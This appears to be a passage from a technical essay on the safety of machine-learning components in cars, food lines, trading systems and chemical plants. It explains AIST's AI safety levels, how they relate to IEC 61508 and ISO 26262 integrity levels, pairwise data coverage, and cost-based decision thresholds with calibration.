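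Developers can also supply some of the missing context. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that software first sort a model's answer into a risk category and then check whether the user has the credentials for that category, such as membership of a research institution. The model's text is the same for everyone, but the system releases it only to users with the right credentials. Wybitul prefers verified credentials to clues in the request because an adversary can easily fake such clues. For the same reason, a trading component would benefit more from verified information about who placed an order than from a better guess based on the order's size.

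### What a claim about component safety has to state

Under all these replies, the supplier still has a duty to describe the setting. Nobody can test the claim "this recogniser is safe", but the supplier could replace it with a testable one: on dry urban roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the recogniser reports at least 99.99% of pedestrians within 40 metres, each within 0.2 seconds, provided that the planning software brakes for every pedestrian reported. This version defines a miss and specifies which pedestrians the rate covers, the conditions, the time limit and what the rest of the system must do. If the claim had included the time limit, the two teams in the table would have noticed their disagreement before the car reached the road.

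The claim also has to list any external checks and human supervision it relies on. AIST points out that the required quality can change when a company adds or removes human monitoring, and says the company should change its quality goals at the same time. For example, if a company tests its cars with a safety driver and later removes the driver, a miss rate that was acceptable during the tests may be too high, even if the model hasn't changed. A supplier also can't assume that the supervision works. In 2018, an Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, despite having a safety driver.

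McDermid and colleagues show where such a claim fits into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. They divide the case into modules. One covers the whole system, including its hazards, redundant parts and human oversight. Another covers a model with a specific purpose, such as identifying pedestrians. The main claim in that module is that the model "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The module also includes a description of the environment and the system, and the assumption that the system's safety analysis has produced the right requirements.

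A claim that a component is safe assumes that the system analysis found every relevant hazard, but the analysis may have missed one. The modular safety case makes clear which team has to look for missed hazards, though some may still go unnoticed. It also lets a carmaker replace the recogniser without rewriting the whole safety argument, provided the new recogniser meets the same requirements under the same conditions.

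### Safety in use and the safety of general models

McDermid and colleagues relate this dispute to a division between two communities. Traditional safety engineers study a product in its setting, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. People who work on the safety of general AI models practise "upstream" safety, testing what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, often before anyone knows where it will be used.

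The paper uses a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. An engineer could not tell from the robot alone which protection to build first. In a care home, the robot touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

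The two communities also seem to accept very different failure rates. A downstream engineer might aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours or fewer, whereas in upstream tests tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this is unacceptable depends on the use. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per hour of operation and the second is per deliberate attack. If one request in ten million were an attack and 30% of attacks succeeded, the model would fail on three requests in a hundred million. But a safety engineer could learn little even from this rate, because attackers can try again and they choose the requests that do the most harm.

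Upstream findings can still be useful downstream. Researchers know that models often do worse when conditions differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. This is too general for a carmaker to act on. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning it into specific questions, such as whether the differences between French and German roads could put a car on an unsafe path. The carmaker would then check whether any signs differ, and whether signs that look the same are also the same size, so that a camera can read them from the same distance. They think a systematic way of doing this needs research.

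Their other suggestion concerns checks that are themselves ML components. Two models trained on the same data are likely to fail in the same situations, which safety engineers call common-mode failure. Suppose a recogniser misses one pedestrian in a thousand and a second model misses one in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the recogniser's misses happen in fog, and the second model also misses all of those pedestrians, both miss about fifty times as often. Developers would find this overlap only by testing the two models together, because it may hardly show in the second model's own miss rate.

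### Designing a system around an uncertain component

In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies accept that ML components will keep making errors and ask what the rest of the system should do about them. Some errors are due to the scene itself, because no camera can see round a corner. Others come from training, because learning methods tend to favour common cases over rare ones and can pick up accidental patterns. One classifier, for example, told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

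Safety engineers have traditionally tried to remove uncertainty. The National Academies want the system to respond to the uncertainty that remains. In their example, a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it approaches, to give the vision system more time and a better view. At 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, so it has about 1.6 seconds before it must start braking. If it immediately slows to 70 km/h at the same rate, it has about 3.5 seconds before it must brake to a stop. The vision system can then analyse about twice as many images, and from closer up, though it is no more accurate on any single image.

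This works only if the recogniser passes its uncertainty on to the planning software. The National Academies therefore want every ML component to report calibrated uncertainty. When a component gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, the pedestrian should go to one of them in 99% of such cases. A simple miss rate doesn't measure this. Two recognisers may miss the same number of pedestrians, but it is easier to build a safe car around one that reports high uncertainty when it is wrong than around one that reports low uncertainty.

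The required accuracy is then a design decision, which the National Academies describe as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the component's error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling its errors elsewhere in the system. A team could spend money on another million images or on a second sensor, and it can only tell which is better by analyzing the whole car.

However, the rest of the system may depend on machine learning too. A car that may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather must detect when those conditions no longer hold. If it uses a learned component to detect fog, that component will sometimes miss it, and the car will continue in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe. Software meant to notice unfamiliar objects has the same problem. Developers can test it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and they cannot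 know before release whether these resemble the ones the car will meet.

For this reason the National Academies want safety requirements for components as well as for the system. They found that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards, and they want developers to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions of use. They would divide those conditions into scenarios and require lower error rates where errors do more harm. In effect, they reach AIST's position, though they start with the system rather than its parts.

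### When a company buys a general model

In the cases so far, someone who knew the intended use could shape the component, or at least choose its training data. A company that builds a product on another company's general model usually cannot. AIST pointed out in its 2023 annex that the model's developer could fix a problem in it but doesn't know how others will use it, while the companies that know the use cannot fix the model directly. The annex separates problems that arise in any use, such as leaks of personal data, from those that depend on the use. Safety is in the second group, so the seller cannot ensure it alone. An invented fact might do no harm when an expert is looking for ideas, but it could injure someone if it appears in instructions for a machine.

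AIST's multimodal guideline applies quality management to the whole system, not only to the bought-in part. The buyer sets quality targets when designing the system, then finds a way to meet them without assuming that the model will behave well. The buyer relies mainly on the surrounding software, which checks the incoming image, writes the instructions for the model and may add information from trusted documents. An output filter then uses fixed rules or another model to check the answer for unsupported or unsuitable statements. If confidence is too low, the software passes the case to a person.

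The buyer decides at the system level whether the product passes in each intended situation, and this decision is final. Component-level tests show whether the model and the surrounding software each contribute to that result. AIST wants the buyer to treat the model version and the software version as a single unit, repeat the tests when either changes, and be able to go back to the previous combination. Otherwise an update by the seller could make the product less safe even if the buyer changed nothing.

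One of the guideline's fictional examples is an assistant for people who inspect bridges and tunnels. A new inspector needs it to name and locate visible defects so that fewer go unnoticed. A chief engineer needs help with the harder judgement of whether several faint signs together mean a repair is urgent. The same bought-in model could serve both, but evidence that it reliably detects cracks would support only the first use.

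Surrounding software handles false statements better than omissions. An output filter can remove a sentence about a crack that isn't there, but if the model misses a crack, there may be no sentence for the filter to check. To find the missed crack, a person or a second model has to examine the image again. AIST has a person make the final decision, but that helps only if the person examines the images as well as the text, and a new inspector who trusts the text may not.

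The buyer therefore still needs to know how often the model misses things, and AIST's evaluation plan includes tests for both misses and false alarms. A company that buys a model can measure the model's safety and design the rest of the system to allow for its errors, or choose another model, but it usually cannot collect better training data and retrain it.

AIST's guideline also assumes that the system calls the model once, checks the answer and then shows it to someone. It excludes AI agents that repeat steps on their own or change anything outside the system, and it leaves security to a later edition. If a trading product's model can place orders itself, filtering the text on the screen would come too late, so the product would have to check orders before they reach the exchange.

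## How much safety a component must have

Once a company knows what harm a component's errors can do, it must decide how much work to put into preventing them. AIST has it choose one of seven AI safety levels (AISL): 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A higher level means more checks on the data, the model and the software, so the choice greatly affects what the component costs to build.

### The scale and its two tables

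AISL 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508. Anything that doesn't need SIL 1 falls into a single category, "no SIL", for which that standard has no special requirements. AIST's fourth edition splits this category into three levels because many products that use machine learning, such as online services and smart devices, can do only slight damage and would otherwise all have the same level. Numbering the new levels with decimals keeps them in order and preserves the match with SIL 1 to 4.

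The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, adapt AIST's first edition to oil and chemical plants. They give another reason why developers need some guidance even when little is at stake. Conventional software with no SIL still goes through standard quality control, but machine learning has no equally established routine.

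The level depends on how severe the harm could be and how far people can avert it. AIST has one table for injuries:

| Worst expected injury | People cannot avert it | People overseeing the system can avert it | A person must always check or operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people die at once | * | * | * |
| Death or injury of one person | * | * | * |
| Permanent disability | * | 2 | 1 |
| Serious injury | * | 1 | 0.2 |
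| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It has another for economic loss:

| Worst expected loss | People cannot avert it | People overseeing the system can avert it | A person must always check or operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the company's survival | (4) | (3) | 2 |
| Seriously disrupts the business | (3) | 2 | 1 |
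| Specific loss too large to ignore | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slight loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means the table is too crude for the case. Developers must then apply IEC 61508, or the equivalent standard for their industry, and give the component the AISL with the same number as its SIL. Brackets mark levels for which AIST has no criteria. "Death or injury of one person" presumably means an accident that could kill, because otherwise every injury would belong in that row.

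The cells all match those in AIST's English third edition. The fourth edition adds a sentence about how often a hazard arises, which neither table takes into account. A hazard that arises every minute and one that arises every ten years get the same level if they are equally severe and avoidable. The Liaison Council says its version treats every hazard as frequent to keep the assessment simple and cautious. AIST's new sentence lets developers use a risk assessment to set a suitable level when frequency makes a difference.

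AIST grades injuries and losses separately but uses the same scale for both. If nobody can avert the harm, a component that could slightly reduce profits needs AISL 1, and so does one that could cause a minor injury. AIST requires the same level of care for both, though it doesn't claim that the harms are equally bad. A company with a limited budget might reasonably spend more on preventing the injury.

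### Failure rates and the two highest levels

IEC 61508 gives each safety integrity level (SIL) a range of permitted failure rates. The rates are per demand for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for all others.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
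| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level is ten times as strict as the one below it. The brake on the machine with the rotating blade, which could fail at most once in a thousand demands, is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The hourly rates apply to a car's object recogniser. By the 3/*n* rule, three million hours of driving without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence that the recogniser has at most one such failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. A thousand test cars driving eight hours a day would need about a year to do this, about ten years for SIL 3 and about a hundred for SIL 4. If the developers retrain the model in the meantime, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the new model may fail where the old one did not.

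This calculation is not AIST's, but it helps to explain why AIST, in its third edition, does not expect anyone to assign AISL 3 or 4 directly to an ML component. If an analysis leads to one of these levels, AIST wants developers to reconsider the design of the whole system so that less depends on the component. In the fourth edition, AIST keeps this advice "for the time being" and leaves criteria for the two levels to future work. It expects that in many products conventional software around the model will provide the protection, and it compares this software to a safety valve.

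### From the system's risk to the component's level

The level for the component comes from an analysis of the whole system. In the fourth edition, AIST sets out the procedure in roughly this order:

1. The developers decide whether the system needs a safety function of about SIL 1 or higher, which means that its failure could cause an injury too serious to ignore. If so, they choose IEC 61508 or an industry standard and follow its process.
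2. They describe what the system is for, where people will use it and what it must achieve. They then list the ways it could fail or conflict with what society expects, and the harm that would follow in each case.
3. They grade each harm. If they have no better method, they can use the two tables, and the highest level they find becomes the level for the system.
4. They divide the system's functions between the ML component and the conventional software and hardware, and work out which parts the system's safety depends on.
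5. They set the component's level. If a functional safety standard applies, the component takes the AISL that matches the SIL assigned to it as software. Otherwise, it starts with the same level as the system.

AIST allows two changes to that starting level. One lowers it by one step, such as from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0.2, if conventional software running alongside or after the component monitors its outputs and corrects the undesirable ones. Developers must be able to assure the quality of this software by established methods. The fourth edition keeps this rule from the third.

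The level is 0 if the component neither contributes to the required safety nor interferes with it. A model that recommends music in a car does not qualify if it runs on the same computer as the object recogniser and can slow the recogniser down, because this can delay the report of a pedestrian. The developers would have to separate the two before giving the music model level 0.

The one-step reduction doesn't apply when developers use a functional safety standard for the risk in question. These standards have their own rules for dividing a requirement between several parts, so applying the reduction as well would count the same protection twice.

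### A car, a food line and a trading model

Suppose a car drives itself at 50 km/h in a city, with nobody watching the road, and its recogniser can miss a pedestrian. The error can kill, so the injury table has an asterisk in every column, and the carmaker has to use ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. It grades a hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in the relevant situation, and by how well people can control the outcome. Here all three get the worst grade, so the event is assigned the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. There is no official conversion, but engineers often treat ASIL D as comparable to SIL 3. The recogniser would then need AISL 3, for which AIST has no criteria.

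The carmaker therefore has to change the design. ISO 26262 lets the carmaker split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, for example into ASIL B for each. The car could have a separate radar system that brakes without using the recogniser's output. ASIL B is usually compared to SIL 1 or 2, so a cautious carmaker would give the recogniser AISL 2. The split is valid only if the two parts don't fail together, for example in heavy rain.

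The food line needs more assumptions. Say that a fragment of hard plastic would cause a minor injury and a shard of glass a serious one, and that a recall would cost the maker a specific sum too large to ignore. The person eating the food can't easily avoid an object they can't see. Human re-checking could then work in three ways:

| Harm from a missed object | No re-check | A worker re-checks only rejected packs | A worker re-checks every pack |
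|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury from plastic | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Serious injury from glass | * | * | 0.2 |
| Recall | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Re-checking only the rejected packs saves good food but doesn't catch missed objects, because those are in packs the component accepted. A factory where someone checks only the reject bin therefore can't use the lower levels on the right.

On a line where only plastic is a risk, the component needs AISL 2 without a re-check and AISL 0.2 if a worker re-checks every pack. The recall determines both levels, since the injury alone would require only 1 and 0.1. If glass is possible and nobody re-checks the accepted packs, the maker must do an analysis under a functional safety standard. If the worst injury from glass is a child choking to death, the analysis is still required even when a worker re-checks every pack.

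In the trading example, the firm has one billion yen in capital and a model that places orders without approval. An oversized order could lose more than the firm's capital, so the level is 4. A supervisor with a stop button would reduce it to 3 if the supervisor could act in time. But a model that sends hundreds of orders a second can ruin the firm before anyone has read the first alert. If a trader has to approve each order, the level is 2, but the firm loses the speed it probably bought the model for.

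Trading limits can serve as an external check. If the firm only applies the one-step reduction, the model's level drops from 4 to 3, which is still too high for AIST's criteria. A limit that makes the worst case less severe can lower the level further. If conventional software reliably stops all trading once losses reach 20 million yen, the firm survives, and its managers might class the loss as specific but not disruptive, which makes the level 2. The firm should not reduce this to 1 because of the same limit, since it already counted the limit when grading the loss. AIST's procedure has no explicit rule against counting it twice. The Liaison Council makes a clearer distinction, in which developers consider protection that is independent of the whole ML system when they grade severity, and use the one-step reduction for a mechanism that corrects the component's outputs.

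### What "corresponds to SIL 2" can mean

AIST attaches no failure rate to any AISL. A component can reach AISL 2 by meeting a list of requirements for its data, model and software, without anyone showing that it fails less than once in a million hours.

IEC 61508 treats conventional software in much the same way. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can estimate from many identical parts. A software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and every copy has the same fault. Part 3 of the standard therefore lists development techniques for each SIL. According to the Liaison Council, setting a required failure probability for software is considered hard.

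This reason is weaker for a trained model, because developers routinely estimate its error rate from test data, which they seldom do for conventional software. For a function that rarely has to act, 300 independent tests without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below one in 100, the limit for SIL 2. A measured rate would therefore be useful alongside the level, if developers state the test conditions for which it holds. The Liaison Council similarly suggests the SIL 1 range, between one failure in 100 demands and one in 10, as a reference for a numerical target that developers can adjust after trials.

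A modest reading of "corresponds to SIL 2" is that the system needs as much safety from this component as it would from a SIL 2 function, so the developers should take comparable care. AIST offers no evidence for the stronger reading, that components built to its AISL 2 requirements fail as rarely as SIL 2 functions. On the modest reading, a SIL assigned to the component determines which AISL it needs, but meeting that AISL doesn't earn the component a SIL. The Liaison Council says explicitly that developers cannot use a component as SIL 1 just because it satisfies AISL 1, and must also conform to IEC 61508.

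AIST calls the match rough, and it conflicts with another of AIST's comparisons, which pairs AISL 0.2 with performance level b in ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related machine controls. Level b permits three to ten dangerous failures in a million hours, which is within the SIL 1 range, but AISL 0.2 is supposed to be below SIL 1.

### Whether the discounts are justified

In both tables, the required level is usually one step lower with human oversight, and two steps lower with a compulsory human check, than when nobody can avert the harm. If each step on AIST's scale represents about a tenfold difference in risk, as it does between SILs, then oversight has to prevent about 90% of the harm to justify the lower level, and a compulsory check about 99%. AIST doesn't state these percentages, but ISO 26262 uses very similar ones. Its controllability ratings depend on whether at least 90% or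 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and each improvement in the rating can lower the ASIL by one level.

A carmaker has to justify its rating, but AIST's tables require only that a person can intervene or always checks. Human checkers often miss rare items. If a worker re-checks every pack but misses 30% of the foreign objects that reach them, the re-check lets through thirty times the number implied by a two-step discount. The worker will probably miss a larger share as the component improves, because foreign objects will reach them less often. A company should therefore measure how many of the component's errors its own staff catch under normal working conditions before it accepts the lower level.

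AIST's reduction for an external check is sometimes too small and sometimes too large. The separate radar in an earlier example prevented 99% of the collisions that the recogniser's errors would have caused, which justifies a reduction of two steps, but AIST allows only one. The reduction can be too large because AIST requires developers to assure the quality of the check but sets no minimum for the share of errors it must cover. For example, an X-ray machine on a food line can reliably find glass and metal but miss most soft plastic. If nine in ten of the objects that the ML component misses are soft plastic, the machine catches at most about a tenth of the misses, but it would need to catch nine tenths to justify a full step.

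The one-step rule is a reasonable default for a check that covers most of the dangerous errors and fails independently of the component. For other checks, developers can replace the rule with an estimate from tests of the component and the check together. IEC 61508 is closer to using such an estimate, since the credit for a protective layer depends on how often that layer fails.

### Sorting by the role of the AI

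ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts uses of AI by their relation to a safety function, whereas AIST grades the harm an error could do. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system while it operates. Level A1 covers AI that can make decisions automatically, and A2 covers AI that cannot, such as AI used for diagnostics. Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop the system, and it is divided in the same way. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the function act more often. At level D, the AI cannot affect the function because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

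The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. No sufficient set of methods is known for Class III.

A recogniser that triggers the brakes by itself is at level A1. It is in Class II if its developers can find adequate methods for testing and analysing it, and otherwise in Class III. A model that adjusts a chemical process to raise output, and has a separate shutdown system behind it, is at level C if its mistakes can trigger extra shutdowns. AIST's level 0 is closest to level D, and both depend on real separation. The scheme doesn't cover the oversized trade, because functional safety is about physical harm.

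Engineers can use a component's usage level and class to judge whether existing methods are suitable for it, but not how much harm its failure could do. AIST's level reflects that harm. It doesn't account for how well the technology is understood, so a small decision tree and a large neural network in the same product get the same AISL. A team would benefit from using both schemes, and from being more reluctant to put a Class III technology in a role with a high AISL.

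TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The parts were still drafts in mid-2025.

### The levels in a chemical plant

The Liaison Council adopted AIST's scale but made it stricter. It forbids developers from giving an ML component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher, citing the state of the international discussion in March 2021. The component can have only AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, and if the analysis leads to SIL 2, the company has to redesign the system. The Council also added monetary thresholds to the severity categories. Direct damage of 100 million yen or more is in the most severe category, along with deaths and disabling injuries, and the threshold for the next category is 10 million yen.

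The Council also gives less credit than AIST for human checks. When a person always confirms a component's decision before anything happens in the plant, AIST's wording points to the right-hand column. The Council puts this case in the middle column and keeps the right-hand one for components that only supply information for a person's own decision. If an error in this case could cause a serious injury, AIST's table gives AISL 0.2, while the Council's has an asterisk and requires a full SIL assessment. The Council's one-step reduction is also narrower than AIST's. The external check must run at all times, its design must follow from a SIL assessment, and it cannot be used to remove an asterisk.

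One of the Council's use cases is a component that looks for early signs of abnormality in many sensor readings. It should predict trouble that would become obvious between about twenty minutes and a few days later. For safety, the component must miss as few signs as possible, identify where the problem is and how serious it is, and report it early enough for someone to act. False alarms count as a performance problem, because they take up the operators' time. An operator checks each alert before acting on it, so the component never shuts down the plant by itself.

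The Council tentatively gives this component AISL 0.1, without deriving the level in detail, and leaves real plants to set their own. In its table, 0.1 fits a component that only supplies information and whose errors could cause at most a very slight injury, less than 10 million yen in direct damage, and a minor loss of profit. The rating is plausible if separate safety systems would still prevent an accident when the component misses a sign.

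However, the stated purpose of the component is to avoid shutdowns caused by accidents. The Council normally lets companies ignore indirect losses such as lost production, but not when preventing those losses is one of the reasons for installing the system. An unplanned shutdown would probably cost a plant more than a minor loss of profit. If so, the table gives AISL 0.2, even if the component only supplies information, unless a suitable external check brings it back to 0.1. At AISL 0.2, the developers would have to meet the second of the Council's three sets of requirements for data, model and software instead of the first.

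## How harmful outputs are made less likely

A harmful output can come from the training data, the model, the rule that turns a probability into a decision, or changes in the world since the developers collected their data. AIST's third edition lists nine internal qualities for developers to check. One of its examples, a self-driving car's traffic-light recogniser whose worst error is missing a red light, shows how these qualities work.

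The nine are problem analysis, data design, coverage, uniformity, adequacy, correctness, stability, software reliability and upkeep in operation. AIST's fourth edition has fourteen, but most of the additions concern fairness, privacy and security. The two that matter most for safety are an initial risk analysis, using methods from standards such as IEC 61508-1 or ISO 26262, and continuous monitoring and record-keeping once the product is in use.

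### From hazards to a list of cases

Problem analysis starts with the attributes of a scene that could affect the recogniser. For traffic lights, AIST lists the colour (green, yellow or red), the time (day or night) and the weather (sunny, cloudy, light rain, heavy rain, snow or fog), and adds that a real list would be longer. These three attributes give 36 combinations (3 × 2 × 6).

Developers have to decide which attributes to manage themselves and which to leave to training. AIST wants them to list anything that changes the correct answer, such as colour, and anything likely to cause more errors, such as glare or the car's speed. They can usually leave small shifts and rotations of the image to training, because software can generate those variants automatically.

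Risk analysis shows where the list needs more detail. In a fault tree analysis, a team starts with an accident, such as the car entering a junction on red, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The recogniser might miss the light because the sun is behind it, snow covers the lamp, or rain on the lens blurs it at night. AIST also suggests looking at earlier products, early trials and NASA's list of 26 generic hazards. It accepts that no number can measure how complete the result is and that only experts can judge this. A situation the team overlooks at this stage will probably go unnoticed until the final system test or until a car encounters it on the road.

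The team also has to distinguish impossible conditions from rare ones. Tokyo has no snow in summer, so the dataset doesn't need to include it. Snow in spring is very rare there, but the car must still cope with it. Unless the team records this distinction, nobody can later tell whether missing data are a problem.

Data design then turns the attributes into cases that the datasets must contain. A team can check all 36 combinations for the traffic lights, but ten attributes with four values each would give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. AIST therefore uses pairwise coverage, a method from software testing that requires every pair of values from different attributes to appear together in at least one case. For the traffic lights, 18 well-chosen cases are enough. The ten attributes have 720 such pairs, and since each case contains 45 of them, a few dozen cases can cover them all.

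Pairwise coverage can miss dangers that need three conditions at once. The 18 cases include only half of the 36 combinations, so a red light at night in heavy rain may not be among them. AIST's rule for important risks addresses this by pairing any combination that the risk analysis has identified as dangerous, such as "red at night", with every value of every other attribute, including heavy rain, snow and fog. A dangerous combination that the analysis missed may still get no data.

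### Rare cases and the natural distribution

Coverage means that each case has enough data and that the data are varied. AIST wants images of traffic lights from every prefecture, not just one city, with their different shapes, heights, distances and surrounding roads. The number of images can be misleading. A camera that takes ten images a second while the car waits a minute at a red light produces 600 images but hardly more information than one. Japan AISI lists excessive similarity among samples as a separate data-quality problem.

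Uniformity means that each case appears in the data as often as it occurs in reality. Models generally have the best average accuracy when developers sample their training data this way. But 100,000 images of Tokyo spread evenly over the year would include only about 400 with snow, which AIST expects on one or two days a year. If a third of those show a red light, and half of the red-light images were taken at night, fewer than 70 show a red light on a snowy night. Collecting 100 examples of a one-in-a-million event this way would take 100 million images.

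A car can't tolerate a missed red light, so a team that needs its traffic-light recogniser to work in snow will train it on a larger share of snow images than occurs naturally. AIST contrasts this with a sales forecast for a Tokyo shop, where giving extra weight to two snowy days could make the forecast worse on all other days and reduce the average profit. The shop can tolerate a bad forecast on a snowy day.

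The extra images can also make the recogniser worse in ordinary weather. Suppose they reduce its miss rate in snow from 10% to 1% but raise it in other weather from 0.10% to 0.12%. If 0.4% of red lights occur in snow, the overall miss rate falls from about 0.14% to 0.12%. But if the rate in other weather rises to 0.15%, the overall rate rises to about 0.15%, which is worse than before. The change would then make sense only if a miss in snow did more harm than one in other weather. To check this, a team must measure the miss rate separately for each kind of weather, even if the training data mix them, and weight the results by how often each kind occurs and how much harm a miss does.

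Japan AISI uses "representativeness" to mean how well a dataset matches real conditions, and distinguishes it from balance between categories. It gives "ignoring rare but critical conditions" as an example of poor representativeness. On this view, a dataset for driving in Tokyo is unrepresentative if it leaves out snow because snow is rare there.

### Labels, models and software

Adequacy concerns each item of data. People who label images need a common rule for traffic lights that are half hidden by a lorry or so distant that they cover only a few pixels. Inconsistent labels make training less effective and limit what a test can show. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect recogniser will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 images, and the team will have to re-examine each of those errors.

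Cleaning the data can also do harm. Software that removes unusual images may delete a picture of a red lamp half covered in snow because it looks like a measurement error. AIST therefore wants a written policy for distinguishing mistakes from rare cases worth learning. Deleting old images keeps the data current but may also remove most of those that show snow.

Correctness means that the model gives the right answers on the data the team has, including test images not used for training. Stability means that it also behaves as expected on other inputs. According to AIST, stability commonly fails in two ways. The model may go wrong on an input far from anything in its training data, or a small disturbance, such as dirt on the lens or a sticker on a sign, may change its answer.

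Software reliability covers the programs around the model. Developers usually train the model on large computers and then run it on a small one in the car, often after compressing it. Compression and different rounding can change the model's answer for a borderline image, so tests of the original model don't fully apply to the version in the car. AIST recommends testing software that reproduces the calculations used in operation or, if that is difficult, testing the whole system.

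### What the safety levels require

The amount of work depends on the component's AI safety level (AISL). The table below lists the main requirements in the third edition, with each column adding to the one before it.

| Internal quality | AISL 0.1 | Added at AISL 0.2 | Added at AISL 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem analysis | Record the main causes of poor quality | Analyse risks to the whole system and link them to attributes | Study earlier findings and use a method such as fault tree analysis |
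| Data design | Define cases for the main risks and their serious combinations | Use pairwise coverage for the most important risks | Set a coverage rule that suits the severity of the risks |
| Coverage | Check that each case has enough unbiased data | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with this | Measure how varied the data are within each case |
| Uniformity | Check that risky cases have enough data | Plan the amount of data for each case in advance | No addition |
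| Adequacy | Agree on labelling rules and check the sources | Control changes to labels and look for tampering | Analyse the risks of the label design and of tampering |
| Correctness | Decide in advance how to handle misses and false alarms | Fix the pass mark in advance and test on additional data | Test the whole system, especially in risky cases |
| Stability | Record the methods used against overfitting | Test on slightly altered data | Give some formal guarantee for data outside the datasets |
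| Software reliability | Select reliable software and record how | Test it under conditions like those in operation | Check it against SIL 1, or higher if the system needs it |
| Upkeep in operation | Plan a response to serious loss of quality | Monitor quality and repeat tests before updates | Set up an organisation for monitoring and test on data from operation |

The requirement for a formal guarantee is unusual because AIST describes the methods for meeting it as recent research that developers might use in future. Such a method can prove, for example, that changing the pixels of a given image by less than a certain amount will not alter the component's answer. This helps against slight noise but not against snow on a lamp, which changes the image far more.

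For AISL 2 and above, AIST starts from the AISL 1 requirements and leaves the additional ones to future work. The fourth edition still does this for problem analysis and data design. The gap is serious because a car, a food line and a trading model can all need AISL 2 even after their makers have redesigned the system, and their developers would have to write the additional requirements themselves.

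### Choosing a decision threshold

A recogniser usually calculates a probability for each possible answer, and a separate rule turns the probabilities into a report. The obvious rule for a traffic light, reporting the most probable colour, does not account for the difference in harm between stopping unnecessarily and driving through a red light.

Let *p* be the probability that the light is red, *c*_FA the cost of a false alarm and *c*_miss the cost of a miss. Reporting red has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *c*_FA, since it does harm only if the light is not red. Not reporting it has an expected cost of *p* · *c*_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

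*p* > *c*_FA / (*c*_FA + *c*_miss)

If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 999, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.001. The recogniser should then report red even when it gives a 99.8% probability that the light is green. Lowering the threshold is one of the easiest ways to reduce misses because it requires no new data or training. It also causes more false alarms, so the costs have to be realistic. On a fast road, where a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind, *c*_FA is larger and the threshold should be higher.

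The formula works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the recogniser gives each image in a group a 0.0005 probability of showing a red light, but 1% of them do. The rule treats them all as not red, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 999, or about 10 per image. Reporting red for all of them would have reduced the expected loss to about 1 per image.

Rebalanced training data can cause this kind of error. Suppose one camera image in a thousand contains a red light, but the developers train on equal numbers of images with and without one. A model that is calibrated on those data will output 0.5 when the real probability is 0.001. If the developers apply the threshold of 0.001 to the raw output, the car will stop whenever the real probability exceeds about one in a million, which may be at almost every light. They first have to convert the output to the real probability, here by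 dividing the odds by 999.

A recogniser can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in particular conditions, such as snow. Suppose that 1% of the images to which it assigns a red-light probability of 0.0005 show snow, and that red lights appear in 1.04% of those and 0.04% of the rest. The average is exactly 0.05%, so the group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, yet the recogniser misses all the red lights in the snowy images. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 images with a true probability of 0.001, the number of red lights will typically vary between about 4 and 16 by chance alone.

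### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

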